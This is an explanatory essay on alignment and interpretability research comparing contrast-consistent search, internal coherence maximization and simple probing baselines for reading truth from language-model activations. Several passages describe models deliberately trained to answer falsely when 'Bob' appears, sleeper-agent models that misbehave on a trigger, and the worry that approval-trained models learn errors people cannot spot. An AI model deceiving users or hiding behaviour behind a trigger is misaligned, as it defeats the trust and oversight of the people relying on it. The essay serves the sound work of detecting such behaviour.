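# When simple baselines beat principled objectives in AI alignment research

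## Principled objectives, simple baselines and how they are compared

AI alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and interpretability research studies the computations inside those systems. Researchers in both fields often derive a method from an argument about what they are looking for, then compare it with a much simpler one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) makes one such comparison, using language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The researchers tried to read the correct answers from the models' internal computations. A method based on the argument that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to one recovered 54% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, while a method that subtracts one average from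 another recovered 72%.

A principled objective is a training loss, score or procedure that its designers derive from an argument about what they seek, such as the claim that true beliefs are consistent under negation. A simple baseline is a standard, easy-to-run method with little theory specific to the problem, used for comparison. The negation argument is about truth and wouldn't help identify whether a text is in French, whereas subtracting the average of one class of labelled examples from the average of the other works the same way for truth, French or anything else with labels. The distinction is a matter of degree, because every method assumes something, and even subtracting averages has a theorem supporting it.

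Safety researchers wanted principled methods because they expected to run out of trustworthy labels. People can grade answers to easy questions, but once a model outperforms the experts, their labels may be missing or systematically wrong, and a classifier trained on them may learn what a person would say instead of what is true. A principled method can instead rely on consistency under negation, which holds whether or not anyone can check the answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) adds that networks may rely on concepts that people lack, and nobody can label examples of a concept they have never thought of. One example is a small network that learned modular addition through a Fourier transform, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect.

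This hope is hard to test because, as Mallen and colleagues point out, an experiment on questions that human experts can't answer would have no correct answers to score against. Researchers therefore use questions with known answers and withhold some of the labels. A defender of a principled method can always reply that its advantage appears on harder questions, where no one has measured it. No benchmark result can refute this reply, which may be right.

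### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of numbers long. These numbers are the model's activations. A list of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, so each input produces one point for each token at each layer.

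A single neuron's activation usually doesn't stand for one thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), for example, describes a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for directions, which combine many neurons. A concept corresponds to a direction **w** if the score **w**·**h** = w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d, computed from the activations **h**, is high for inputs that have the concept and low for inputs that lack it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also includes a causal condition, that adding **w** to the activations should push the model's behaviour towards the concept, which a direction can fail even when its score tracks the concept.

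Many concepts behave this way, but some do not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. It also describes an experiment on a network trained on games of Othello, in which linear classifiers could tell black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but the player's own stones from the opponent's with 99%. A failed search for a direction may just mean that the researcher picked the wrong description of the concept.

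### Three ways to find a direction

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations. The usual version, logistic regression, adjusts **w** step by step until the scores separate the labelled positives from the labelled negatives as well as possible. Difference in means skips the training and sets

**w** = (mean of the positives) − (mean of the negatives).

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, but someone must still work out what that direction means and which end is which.

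In an example with four two-dimensional activations, the positives are (4, 2) and (2, −2), with mean (3, 0), and the negatives are (2, 2) and (0, −2), with mean (1, 0). Difference in means gives **w** = (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (2, 0), so the point (4, 2) scores 2×4 + 0×2 = 8. On the same points, logistic regression without a weight penalty converges to the direction (2, −1), and PCA gives roughly (1, 1.6).

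| Point | Label | Difference in means (2, 0) | Linear probe (2, −1) | PCA (1, 1.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 2) | positive | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |
| (2, −2) | positive | 4 | 6 | −1.2 |
| (2, 2) | negative | 4 | 2 | 5.2 |
| (0, −2) | negative | 0 | 2 | −3.2 |

Within each class, the two points differ by (2, 4) for reasons unrelated to the concept. PCA's direction mostly follows this difference. The probe's direction is perpendicular to it, which cancels it and separates the classes perfectly. Difference in means doesn't correct for it and leaves one positive tied with one negative.

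The probe may lose its advantage on new data. Suppose the data include a negative at (1, −4), where the irrelevant variation takes a different form. The probe scores it 2×1 + 4 = 6, the same as a positive, while difference in means scores it 2, below both positives.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a similar picture to argue that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. In their experiments on true and false statements, difference in means classified about as accurately as logistic regression on the larger Llama 2 models, and less accurately on the smallest. When they shifted activations along each direction to make a model treat false statements as true, or the reverse, difference in means had the stronger effect in seven of eight conditions. The two methods can also find nearly perpendicular directions. In *How Language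 Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models rank instructions, both methods separated the classes cleanly, but the cosine similarity between their directions averaged 0.069, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

The theorem in favour of difference in means comes from a blog post by EleutherAI, a research group. It allows for noisy labels and for a model that relies on a concept only correlated with the labelled one. It assumes only that a linear readout of the model's own concept would predict the labels better than a constant guess. That readout must then have a positive inner product with the difference in means, and among all directions of a given length, the difference in means has the best worst-case effect when added to the activations. The post offers this as an explanation of existing results. The theorem covers editing activations, and the post leaves open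 why the same direction also reads concepts out so robustly.

How well PCA works depends on what else varies in the data. Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements separate in the top two components, but they had built datasets in which little besides truth varied. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a trained truth direction accounted for only 0.5–1% of the variance on three tasks, while another direction accounted for 28–36%, so the first component would have missed truth. On another task the truth direction accounted for 14%, more than any direction orthogonal to it. One remedy is to build contrast pairs, two inputs that are identical except that one asserts an answer and the other denies it, and to run PCA on the differences within pairs. Topic and wording then largely cancel out.

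### Scores and test data

Detectors are usually compared by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1. The four points above form four positive–negative pairs. The probe orders all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Difference in means orders three correctly and ties on the other, which gives 0.875. PCA orders three correctly and one wrongly, which gives 0.75.

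Researchers can compute AUROC without choosing a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Anyone who deploys the detector still has to choose one, weighing false alarms against misses.

The percentages in the quirky-model experiment are rescaled AUROCs. Zero is the average AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's wrong answers (0.53), and 100% is the average for a probe trained on correct labels in truthful contexts (0.87). A score of 72% is therefore an AUROC of about 0.77, and 54% is about 0.71, so the two results look closer in raw AUROC.

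The choice of test data matters at least as much as the score. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from that data. Mallen and colleagues trained their probes on the easiest quarter of questions in truthful contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in contexts where the model gave Bob's answers. Their best probe, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap when only the truthfulness of the context changed, and 75% when the questions also got harder.

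Tests of this kind expose shortcuts. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, with no reference to truth. These probes did well on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where true statements also tend to be likely, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones. A researcher who had tested only on the vocabulary statements might have wrongly concluded that the probes detected truth.

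Simple methods sometimes generalize well beyond the examples used to build them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". Their examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet the resulting direction identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. It probably did so well because the test was easy, with triggered and untriggered inputs so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated them.

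### What makes a comparison fair

The principled objective and the simple baseline should get the same data, labels, tuning effort and compute. Machine learning papers have often tuned methods unequally. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021), on image classification with few examples, found that researchers had typically tuned their own methods and left the baseline at default settings meant for large datasets. A properly tuned baseline beat the published baselines by wide margins, while retuning improved the proposed methods much less. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) tuned every loss function by the same procedure and found that the differences between them shrank significantly. Unequal compute can also lead to unequal tuning, because a laboratory with a large budget can search longer for good settings for its favoured method. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022)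 therefore recommends equal tuning and computing budgets for all the models in a comparison.

When methods use a model's activations, comparing them on the same data also requires giving them the same activations. Mallen and colleagues warn against directly comparing probes that read contrast pairs with probes that read only the end of the prompt. A similar problem arises in comparisons involving sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that classifiers built on these features lost some of their apparent lead over the ordinary baseline once researchers let the baseline pool activations across a text in a comparable way.

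The comparison of 72% with 54% breaks the condition about labels, because difference in means used correct labels for the easy questions, whereas the consistency method needed labels only to settle which end of its direction meant "true". PCA on the contrast pairs, which also did without those labels, recovered 54% too. Both comparisons are worth making. The one with difference in means helps in deciding whether to do without labels when some good ones exist. The one with PCA shows that using the argument about negation did not, on average, improve on standard statistics on this test.

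### Three ways to lose

A principled method may score lower than a simple baseline. Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders did worse than plain probes at detecting concepts when labels were available. If the comparison is fair, there is little reason to use the principled method for that task, though it may still suit another, such as discovering concepts that nobody has labelled, which a probe cannot do.

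A principled objective may only tie with a simple baseline, despite taking more work. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These near ties cast as much doubt on the measurements as on the autoencoders. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) states the usual rule that in a tie the simpler method is better. A safety researcher might want an exception for a method that should keep working when labels are no longer available, but that expectation needs its own evidence.

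A principled objective's failure is hardest to notice when the new method does improve results, but the improvement comes from another ingredient. New methods often combine a new loss function with a new way of preparing the data and perhaps a better choice of layer. If the combination beats an old method that has none of these, the argument behind the loss gets the credit. In the quirky-model experiment, switching from ordinary prompts to contrast pairs raised logistic regression from 68% to 75%, with no new theory in its loss. To find out what a principled loss contributes, an experimenter has to keep the pairs and change only the loss.

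## Contrast-consistent search and the search for truth in activations

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the consistency method that recovered 54% of the gap in the quirky-model experiment. Burns and colleagues worried that a model trained to imitate people would repeat their misconceptions, and that a model trained to win people's approval would learn to make errors people can't spot. Such a model might still represent what is true, because truth helps with many tasks. They therefore tried to read the answers to yes-no questions directly from activations, without using human labels or the model's own answers. They assumed that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a model share.

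### How the method works

The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and records the model's activations for each. One is true and the other is false, but they also differ in their last word, so a direction that only separated "Yes" from "No" would be perfectly consistent under negation.

Normalization removes the effect of the last word, "Yes" or "No". The researcher subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each one, then divides by their standard deviation, and does the same separately for "No". The word "Yes" shifts every "Yes" activation in roughly the same way, so subtracting the average removes the shift. The difference between true and false completions remains, because only some of the "Yes" completions are true. Burns and colleagues note that the method doesn't work at all without subtracting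 the averages, while dividing by the standard deviation matters less.

A probe then converts each normalized activation **h** into a probability, p(x) = σ(**w**·**h** + b), where the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts **w** and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could make it zero by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence term, penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04.

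| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To answer the question, the researcher averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which for the first row gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, a "Yes". The second row has the same loss but gives the opposite answer, so the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and kept the more accurate one, which uses one bit of information from the labels. They also sketched a way to choose between the two without labels.

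### The first results, and two simpler methods

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including movie reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They mainly compared contrast-consistent search with zero-shot prompting, in which the model answers the question directly, adjusted so that the model chose each answer equally often. They also trained logistic regression on the labels as a ceiling.

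The same paper also tests two simpler methods on the same contrast pairs. Both start from the difference between the two normalized activations in each pair. One runs PCA on these differences and takes the top component. The other looks for a direction along which the differences form two clusters. Neither uses a loss derived from the laws of probability.

| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
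| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot, adjusted | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Two-clump search | 62.6 | 76.8 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 79.3 | 69.8 |
| PCA on differences | 64.6 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 69.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.0 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The means exclude a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On T0, PCA scored 58.9%, far below the 77.6% for CCS.

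The researcher Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that the simple methods reach 97% and 98% of the accuracy of CCS. He concluded that most of its performance comes from the contrast pairs, not from the new loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) cites this argument and reports that its own experiments largely agree with it.

The ratios make the simple methods look somewhat closer to CCS than they are, since guessing already gets 50%. Measured against zero-shot prompting, CCS gains 4.0 points, the two-clump search 2.6 and PCA 2.0, so the simple methods lose between a third and a half of the gain. This difference may come from the threshold rather than the CCS loss function, because CCS learns its threshold b, while Burns and colleagues fixed it at zero for the other two methods. Emmons suggested comparing AUROCs, which don't depend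 on a threshold.

Burns and colleagues had other evidence that CCS was finding something like truth. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This second result is weaker than it looks, because most of the other models weren't misled and a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The misleading prefix may therefore have hurt zero-shot accuracy just by being unusual text.

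### What PCA has in common with the loss

PCA does nearly as well partly because, on contrast pairs, it is already looking for confidence and consistency. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, set out the algebra. Let X be the score of a "Yes" activation along some direction and Y the score of the matching "No" activation. PCA on the differences picks the direction, among all those of length one, with the largest variance of X − Y. Expanding that variance gives

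Var(X − Y) = E[(X − Y)²] − (E[X] − E[Y])²
= E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY] − (E[X] − E[Y])².

Normalization has already made both averages zero, so the last term vanishes:

Var(X − Y) = (E[X²] + E[Y²]) − 2E[XY].

The bracket is large when scores lie far from zero in either direction, which corresponds to confidence. The term −2E[XY] is large when the two scores in a pair have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Suppose a direction scores two pairs as (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The bracket is 4 + 4 = 8 and −2E[XY] is also 8, so the variance is 16. A direction that scores them as (2, 2) and (−2, −2) is just as confident, but its −2E[XY] is −8, so its variance is zero.

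The argument about negation was useful because it led Burns and colleagues to build contrast pairs, and anyone who subtracts one half of a pair from the other is using the argument too. The comparison with PCA gives reason to doubt that a special loss is needed on top of the pairs.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of that loss separately. They used Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which CCS works well (87% to 100% accuracy). With only the confidence term, accuracy was still 81% to 100%. With only the consistency term, which is the one based on the argument about probabilities, accuracy fell to 60% to 70%. Without the confidence term, the probe can settle on 0.5 for every input, but accuracy stayed low even when Schouten and Bloem prevented this by other means.

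They found that the confidence term pulled the probe towards directions with high variance. On movie reviews, probes trained with that term alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. This helps explain why training on consistency alone failed. Along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, every score is close to zero and every probability is close to 0.5, so each pair sums to about one whatever the statements say. Consistency is therefore informative only along directions where the scores vary enough that they could have been inconsistent.

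### Random directions and many directions

Because each probe is scored on the better of the two labellings, none can score below 50%. Mallen and colleagues cite a finding by Fabien Roger that some probes with random weights reach high scores through this choice of labelling alone. In Roger's tests, the trained CCS probes beat the random ones, though not by a huge margin. An untrained probe is therefore a fairer baseline than 50% for this kind of method.

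Roger also ran CCS repeatedly on the same data, forcing each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, the first direction scored 92% and the second 91%. Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could check each one, and this result counts against that. But it doesn't show that the model holds 20 separate sets of beliefs. When Roger removed a single direction from the activations, the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, both CCS and supervised probes dropped to about chance, so the 20 directions may each have captured part of the same information.

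His results for the loss itself were perhaps the most damaging to the theory. On new questions the loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is what a probe would get by answering 0.4 every time. The probes often gave "Yes" and "No" probabilities that didn't sum to anything near one, but they still classified well because the average of the two tended to fall on the right side of 0.5.

### A proof that arbitrary features fit

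Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, disputed the claim that few features besides truth satisfy the loss. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, let h = 1 if the question has the property and h = 0 if not. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h then has zero loss. Its two probabilities always sum to one, so the consistency term is zero, and one of them is always zero, so the confidence term is zero as well. Yet the probe's answer only indicates whether the question has the property.

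A second theorem covers probes with an imperfect loss. Subtracting both of a question's probabilities from one, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, flips the answer but leaves their sum 0.1 away from one. The confidence term is also unchanged, because the theorem uses a corrected version that treats probabilities near one as being as confident as those near zero. Choosing which questions to flip can therefore make any probe give any desired set of answers without changing its loss.

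Farquhar and colleagues state that their theorems prove only that such probes exist as functions, not that a linear probe on a real model's activations can express them or that training would find them. A linear probe can't count letters, for example, unless the model represents the count along some direction. The success of CCS therefore depends on which features a model represents and which of them training tends to select, and the argument about negation doesn't establish either.

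Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts to see what training does pick. In the first experiment, they appended "Banana" to a random half of the movie-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of CCS, PCA and another clustering method at classifying the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and the other clustering method had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed". CCS learned to do this perfectly in a substantial share of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting points.

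In a more realistic version, the prompt included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. On a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view several times. Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the direction the probes found might just register whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's sentence, rather than represent her beliefs.

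A third experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. The prompt showed her answering questions about the topic of a text correctly, except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while PCA and clustering mostly gave the right one, so the principled loss was more fragile here than the simple baselines. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy on the same questions improved when the prompt included instructions to interpret each one literally.

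When Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on other models, some results held up better than others. On Mistral 7B, random words brought CCS down to 53%, in line with the original result. Alice's stated opinion generally had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and the implicit opinion had no comparable effect on any of the three models tested in the replication.

### Did the proof explain the experiments?

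The "Banana" result puzzled Samuel Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*. The word is the same in both halves of a contrast pair, so a probe that detects "Banana" would give both halves the same probability. If that probability were 1, the loss would be 1 + 1 = 2, so CCS should strongly avoid such a probe.

Rohin Shah, one of the paper's co-authors, answered that the probe had learned a combination of the word and the label. It gives a high probability when the prompt has "Banana" and the label "positive", or "Shed" and the label "negative". Within a pair, the word stays fixed while the label changes, so one probability is high and the other low, and the loss is small. Averaging p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁻) cancels the effect of the label, so the answer depends only on the word. This is the probe in the first theorem, with h indicating whether the prompt contains "Banana".

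The combination is an exclusive or (XOR), which depends on whether two features agree or differ. A linear probe can't compute it from the two features. If the four possible cases sit at the corners of a square, the XOR puts opposite corners in the same class, and no straight line separates one opposite pair from the other. The explanation therefore requires the model to have computed the XOR and stored it along a separate direction. Shah claimed that language models do this even for pairs of features with no obvious use in combination.

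Marks thought the claim was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024). He took true and false statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. There is no reason for Llama 2 13B to compute whether a statement is either Alice's or negated but not both, yet a linear probe classified this combination almost perfectly. Marks then centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, much as CCS does with "Yes" and "No". A probe could no longer detect negation but could still detect the combination, and Marks conceded that "Rohin was right and I was wrong".

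Others were less sure how general this is. One commenter tried a similar combination on a different model, pairing Alice's name with the sentiment of a product review. Probes scored over 90% on the two features separately and at most 75% on their XOR. Marks pointed out that linear probes often generalize to new kinds of data, which they would almost never do if models represented every XOR as strongly as the features in it. Most XOR directions are therefore probably weak. The explanation is still possible, and it is the best available for a distraction as blunt as "Banana", but Marks tested Llama 2, not the Chinchilla activations on which the probes had gone wrong.

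If Shah's explanation is right, the whole approach has a problem. On movie reviews, the feature CCS is supposed to find is also an XOR, since a completed prompt is true when its label matches the review's sentiment. The distracting feature therefore has the same logical form as the target, and the loss doesn't favour either one.

### Testing on models that give wrong answers

Distracting words are artificial, and most of the models in these experiments had no particular tendency to give false answers. The quirky models of Mallen and colleagues come closer to the situation for which Burns and colleagues designed CCS. They trained eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 models. The training labels were correct when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and followed a systematic mistake when it mentioned "Bob". For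 example, Bob accepts the answer to an addition problem if its first digit is one too high.

The model's activations on Bob's prompts still encode the truth. A logistic regression probe trained on them with the correct labels recovered 98% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. The main test was whether a probe trained only on Alice's easy questions could identify the truth on Bob's hard ones. Unlike the supervised probes, CCS and PCA needed labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

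| Method | Activations | Labels used in training | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | end of prompt | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
| Difference in means | end of prompt | Alice's easy questions | 69% |
| Difference in means | contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 72% |
| Logistic regression | contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | contrast pairs | direction of "true" only | 54% |
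| PCA on differences | contrast pairs | direction of "true" only | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | contrast pairs | direction of "true" only | 15% |
| PCA on differences, trained on all questions | contrast pairs | direction of "true" only | 36% |

The last two rows matter most for the original argument. Doing without labels is useful because it allows training on every question, including hard ones and those the model answers falsely. CCS, with its principled objective, tied with PCA when both were trained on carefully chosen easy questions. When Mallen and colleagues trained on all the questions, as the designers of CCS had intended, both methods did worse despite the more relevant data. CCS fell from 54% to 15%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58, while PCA fell to 36%, or about 0.65.

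Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". Given the experiments with Alice's opinion, a plausible reason is that mixing Alice's and Bob's prompts introduces prominent differences unrelated to truth.

Results varied considerably with the task and the wording of the prompt. On sentiment classification, CCS recovered 93% of the gap, about the same as logistic regression on contrast pairs (92%). On judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, CCS recovered 35% and logistic regression 86%. When the researchers phrased questions in ten or more different ways for Mistral 7B, CCS recovered −1% and PCA 6%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 83%. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" restored much of the lost performance. PCA trained on all questions then reached 67%, compared with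 65% for logistic regression on contrast pairs and 78% for difference in means.

One advantage of the unsupervised probes, CCS and PCA, is that they rarely switched to giving Bob's answers when Bob appeared in the prompt. Supervised probes on the later layers of a model sometimes did, so they required a careful choice of layer. Mallen and colleagues suggest designing a supervised method with the same tendency not to switch. The accuracy of CCS and PCA on Alice's easy questions was also a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues also used the quirky models to test anomaly detectors, which flag untrustworthy answers without trying to correct them.

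### Attempted repairs

Several groups have tried to improve contrast-consistent search while keeping its central idea. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) replaced the loss with one based on the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its members. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the new loss improved accuracy even though the probes' outputs clustered around 0.5, which makes them hard to interpret as a model's degrees of belief.

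Laurito and colleagues changed the normalization but not the loss. Their procedure, cluster normalization, first averages the two activations in each pair. This should cancel the differences between them, including which one is true, and leave what they share, such as the word "Banana". A clustering algorithm then groups similar averages, and the researcher normalizes the "Yes" and "No" activations within each group. Among prompts that all contain "Banana", the troublesome XOR of word and label is equivalent to the label, so subtracting the group's average "Yes" and "No" activations removes it.

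| Accuracy on Mistral 7B | Random words | Alice's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 77% | 77% |
| PCA on differences | 51% | 68% |
| PCA with cluster normalization | 81% | 69% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94% | 85% |

Cluster normalization works well against random words, where it improves PCA even more than CCS. With Alice's opinion, it improves CCS a lot and PCA hardly at all. It doesn't help when accuracy depends on the wording of the instructions. On a dataset of common misconceptions, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one about a careful professor, and cluster normalization left both figures almost unchanged. Laurito and colleagues don't claim to have separated what a model knows from what a character it is imitating would know.

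Cluster normalization also assumes that the averages contain no information about the answer, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. If the averages separated positive reviews from negative ones, the true completions within each group would all have the same label, and normalizing would remove the answer along with the distraction. The assumption seemed to hold in their data, but a researcher without labels would have trouble checking it elsewhere.

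Schouten and Bloem's repair follows from their diagnosis that consistency only matters relative to how much the activations vary. One version finds the direction in which the variance of the differences most exceeds the variance of the activations. This drops the confidence part of the earlier formula, E[X²] + E[Y²], and keeps −2E[XY]. Standard linear algebra gives the solution directly, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. Where CCS gives stable results, the new method matches it almost exactly.

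Their experiments also include the clearest cases in which PCA isn't good enough. When they read activations at the full stop after the answer, PCA did considerably worse than CCS on three of nine datasets, probably because it picked a direction with high overall variance instead of the one that tracked truth.

| Accuracy at the full stop | Comparisons of numbers | Locations of cities | Amazon reviews |
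| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA on differences | 56% | 51% | 53% |
| CCS (median of 30 runs) | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Schouten and Bloem's method | 93% | 99% | 93% |

On these datasets, a method that gives more weight to consistency beats PCA by about 40 points. PCA's output still contained the information, since its second or fourth component classified the statements in each dataset with at least 92% accuracy. But someone without labels wouldn't have known to pick that component.

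Schouten and Bloem's own method has the same difficulty on COPA, a dataset about the causes and effects of everyday events. Its top direction did no better than chance at finding the right answer. The examples with the most extreme scores showed that this direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, because the two answers often differed in pleasantness as well as correctness. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. The method does provide a warning, since it measures how strongly the pairs contrast along each direction, and on COPA two directions stood out instead of the expected one.

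Researchers are still building on CCS. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), for example, uses it as the basis for measures of how robust a model's latent knowledge is. All these versions need someone to construct the pairs, and as Sharkey and colleagues point out, that requires data with clear positive and negative cases. People who knew the right answers wrote the COPA questions, but the pairs still differed in a second way that nobody intended.

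## Internal coherence maximization and labelling without human labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a feature that is consistent across the two halves of each pair, but Farquhar and colleagues showed that many features besides truth meet this requirement. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out more of the alternatives by also requiring that a model be able to predict each answer from the answers to all the other questions. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), is a form of unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to apply what it knows to a task without human labels for that task. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and it included Collin Burns, who had introduced CCS.

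### Scoring a set of labels

ICM works on a model's predictions and doesn't use its activations. The researcher starts with a list of claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has had no training as an assistant. The goal is to label every claim "True" or "False". For a set D of claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the mutual predictability is

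P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims).

To get each probability, the researcher puts the other claims and their labels into the prompt as examples, adds claim xᵢ at the end, and reads the probability the model assigns to the label yᵢ.

Predictability alone has a trivial solution, since labelling everything "True" makes every label easy to guess. A second term, I(D), therefore counts contradictions under simple rules: two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B isn't better than A. The full score is

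U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D).

Wen and colleagues illustrate internal coherence maximization (ICM) with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The rules allow only one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Two are mixed, such as the one that rates both honesty and cheating as more harmless, so the labels in one pair don't help predict those in the other. The other two follow either harmlessness or its opposite in both pairs. The model assigns the harmlessness labelling a higher probability because it has learned what "harmless" means, so ICM can determine which side to label "true", which the CCS loss cannot do.

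Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50, which makes contradictions cheap. The formula counts a contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so it costs 2 points, the same as lowering the model's probability for a single label from 0.90 to 0.86. This probably explains why they found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, and why they added a separate repair step to the search:

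1. Give eight randomly chosen claims random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim and give it whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the current labels.
3. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
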